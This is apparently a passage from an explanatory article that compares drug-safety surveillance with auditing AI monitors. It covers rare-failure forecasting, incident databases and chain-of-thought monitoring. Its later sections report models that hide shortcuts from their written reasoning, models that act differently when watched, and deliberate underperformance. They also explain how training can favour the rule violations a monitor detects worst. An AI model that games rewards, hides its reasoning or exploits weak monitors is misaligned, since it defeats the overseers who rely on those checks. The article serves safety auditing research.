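- **Sensitivity with its lower limit:** for all cases, for the rarest important type of case and for each patient group at particular risk. For the reviewer that found 1 of 10 cases in patients over 75, the 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 45%. If a group had no true cases, the result should read "not tested".
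- **Precision at the real prevalence:** together with the number of false alarms that staff would have to read for each true case.
- **The rejected reports:** how many people read, how they chose them, what they found and how many misses remain possible.
- **The serious mistakes:** a description of each important miss and its likely consequence for the patient.
- **A comparison on the same cases:** the existing method, the AI alone, and the AI with the people who will use it. A standard MedDRA search found 62% of the pregnancy reports with a precision of 74%, which makes the program's 75% and 92% much easier to judge.

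## What this record implies for auditing AI reviewers outside medicine

Banks use AI reviewers to look for fraud, social networks use them to find harmful posts, and AI companies use them to detect misuse of their chatbots. AI reviewers also check other AI systems. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes it as now common for one language model to review an AI agent's actions so that software can block harmful ones in time. Like statistical screening for drug harms, AI review came into wide use before its performance was well measured. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

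The same arithmetic of rare cases applies outside medicine, with more extreme numbers. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the use of language models at billions of queries a day. Suppose an AI reviewer reads a billion queries and one in a million is a serious attempt at misuse. With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, it would find 800 of the 1,000 attempts and raise about a million false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. The company could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but the reviewer would then probably miss the attempts that least resemble known misuse.

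A test that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. If a model fails dangerously once in 10 million queries, a test of 10,000 queries has about a 0.1% chance of including a failure, while a billion queries would produce about 100. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use. More realistic tests don't remove the problem. According to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), OpenAI estimates how often behaviours occur by simulating ordinary use, but the simulation loses resolution for sufficiently rare events.

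### Forecasting failures from a small test

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, learn more from a small test by measuring how close each query came to causing a failure. They use the elicitation probability (p), the chance that a single response to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with a p of 1 in 1,000 will almost always look safe to a tester who runs it once.

The forecast has five steps:

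1. Measure p for every test query, either by running the query many times or by reading the probability of a particular output from the model itself.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line to the highest score expected among n queries, ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a. The slope a is negative.
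5. Convert that score back to a probability, p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. The line implies that −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In the invented example below, that factor is 0.75.

| Queries | −ln p of the worst query | Chance that one response to it is a failure |
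|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | About 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 3.89 | About 1 in 49 |

To test the method, the investigators had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, asking how to make it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

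The average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of these forecasts probably involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Even so, a developer who relied on a single forecast could be badly misled.

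A simpler method fits a curve to all the test queries instead of the top ten. It underestimated the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. This resembles dilution in drug data, because the many harmless queries largely determine the shape of the curve.

The closest parallel to a patient subgroup is a system prompt, the instructions a business uses to adapt a model to its purpose. A model may behave well under nearly all system prompts and badly under a few. In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 of them and asked the model multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error rose to 14 points when no prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs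 a forecast.

The forecasts also assume that real queries resemble the test queries. If one real query in 50,000 comes from a kind of user the test left out, the ten highest scores contain no information about those users. People who want to misuse a model also change their queries when the first ones fail. The experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000, whereas going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a factor of a million.

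Mistakes by an AI reviewer could also distort the forecast. Suppose a reviewer with 99% specificity judges the responses to a query that fails once in 1,000 tries. It would flag about 11 responses in 1,000, ten of them wrongly, so the forecast would be based mostly on the reviewer's errors. Jones and colleagues largely avoided this problem by looking for a specific sentence or keyword, but that method misses harmful answers that are worded differently.

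Later work has improved parts of the method without yet showing that it works at full scale:

- *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst of the other 70%, and the forecasts were reliable. But this extends the test only 2.3-fold. The queries were 25 wordings each of 309 requests, so a random split would put versions of nearly every request in both parts.
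- *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers more precise estimates of individual rare probabilities, which could serve as inputs to the forecast.
- *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case. An agent that fails predictably may still fail often, but its operator has a better basis for deciding whether to use it.

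### Collecting AI incidents as drug reactions are collected

Forecasts miss failures that nobody thought to define, which is one reason to collect reports from users. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) proposes an adverse event reporting system for AI and compares it with VAERS and FAERS, the American systems for vaccines and drugs.

*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) compares two existing voluntary collections of AI incident reports, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. Anyone can submit an incident to either, though nobody has an incentive to, and staff review submissions before publication. The two record different details, which makes it hard to combine them and look for a pattern of harm in a subgroup such as teenagers.

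The AI Incident Database held 657 incidents in May 2024. By October 2025 it held 1,200, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026). This 83% increase could reflect more harm per use, more use or more attention from journalists. Separating these explanations requires a count of uses, which the database doesn't have.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* uses stand-ins for the missing count. For driverless cars, it uses the miles they drove in California, a sensible measure because crashes per mile is a meaningful rate. For deepfakes, it uses the number of people who starred the main open-source tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This measure is much weaker because one person with one tool can make thousands of fakes. The model also uses Google search trends to estimate how much of a rise in reports comes from publicity, which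 also complicated the cetirizine reports after 2008.

Drug databases have no count of uses either, but disproportionality analysis works tolerably with tens of millions of reports. With only 1,200 incidents spread over many AI systems and kinds of harm, most combinations of system and harm would probably have fewer than the usual minimum of three reports. But the count of uses could be easier to get than it is for drugs, because a company that runs a chatbot can count its conversations and could give regulators the total. Nobody has that total for models that people download and run themselves.

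*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) identifies another error, treating missing data as an absence of harm. It recommends grading the evidence and giving no result when there is too little. Legal duties to report AI incidents are narrow and differ between countries, so most AI systems in use fall outside them. Victims also may not know there is anything to report. A patient usually knows which tablet she took, but a bank customer may never learn that her account was frozen because software mistook her for a fraudster.

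### Fewer reports, more of the problem

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an auditor can check that reasoning for signs of trouble. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues found that one model could detect cheating in another's written reasoning, often far better than from its actions and answers alone. The paper also warns that models may learn to hide misbehavior from their written reasoning, a danger that an accident at Google has since illustrated.

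*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
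| Talk of shortcuts in its reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of shortcuts taken without mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts by the end for every 100 at the start. The number taken without mention rose from 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A reviewer that only counted words about shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement.

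Google could see the problem because it examined the solutions as well as the reasoning. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall. Both runs were small and neither produced a released model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar accident, in which an error exposed about 8% of written reasoning to the reward in training and went unnoticed for a long time.

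A similar thing could happen in a hospital that blamed nurses for every drug reaction they reported. Reports would fall, and only a separate check of patients' records would show whether reactions had fallen too.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentive in general terms. Suppose a model gains 1 extra point in training for breaking a rule and loses 5 when caught. If the monitor catches 80% of one kind of violation, the average penalty is 4 points, so training discourages it. If it catches only 10% of another kind, the average penalty is 0.5 points, so training rewards it. The argument is theoretical, but it is a reason to measure a monitor's sensitivity separately for each kind of violation, because training could push the model towards the violations the monitor detects worst even if its average sensitivity is good.

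### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Unlike tablets, AI models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are monitored, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's research. OpenAI has found that models increasingly reason about tests and oversight, and warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in what they write. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. Developers take the possibility of such behavior seriously enough that Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

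A good score on a test that is easy to recognize as a test may overstate how well a model behaves in use. The same applies to a language model used as a reviewer, so auditors need to plant cases that look like its ordinary work and also sample its real use.

AI systems also change much faster than drugs. In July 2026, 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026) reported that Google had announced Gemini 3.6 Flash while still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro. By October, Google was publishing its safety account of Gemini 4 Argon. Cetirizine remained the same drug throughout the 29 years before its formal warning. Incident reports can arrive months after the event, when the model may be out of use and its successor may not share the fault.

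Cases also accumulate faster, which partly makes up for this. A failure that affects one query in 100 million would occur about ten times in a billion queries. A widely used model could therefore produce enough cases to study within days, if anyone recognised them.

The biggest advantage over drug trials is that testers can rerun a model. A tester can run one query 1,000 times, change a single detail, such as the user's stated age, and run it 1,000 times more. If failures rise from 10 to 30, chance is an unlikely explanation. Drug trials can't do this, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Testers can also write as many queries as they like to represent a small group of users, whereas a drug trial has to find enough patients from that group.

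Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the model detects the test every time. Repetition also measures only the model's output, so a tester can find out how often a chatbot gives a distressed teenager dangerous advice, but not how often such teenagers follow it.

To rerun a reported failure, investigators need the exact model version, its system prompt and the full conversation. An incident form could include a field for each. Companies would also have to keep each version available to investigators after they stop selling it.
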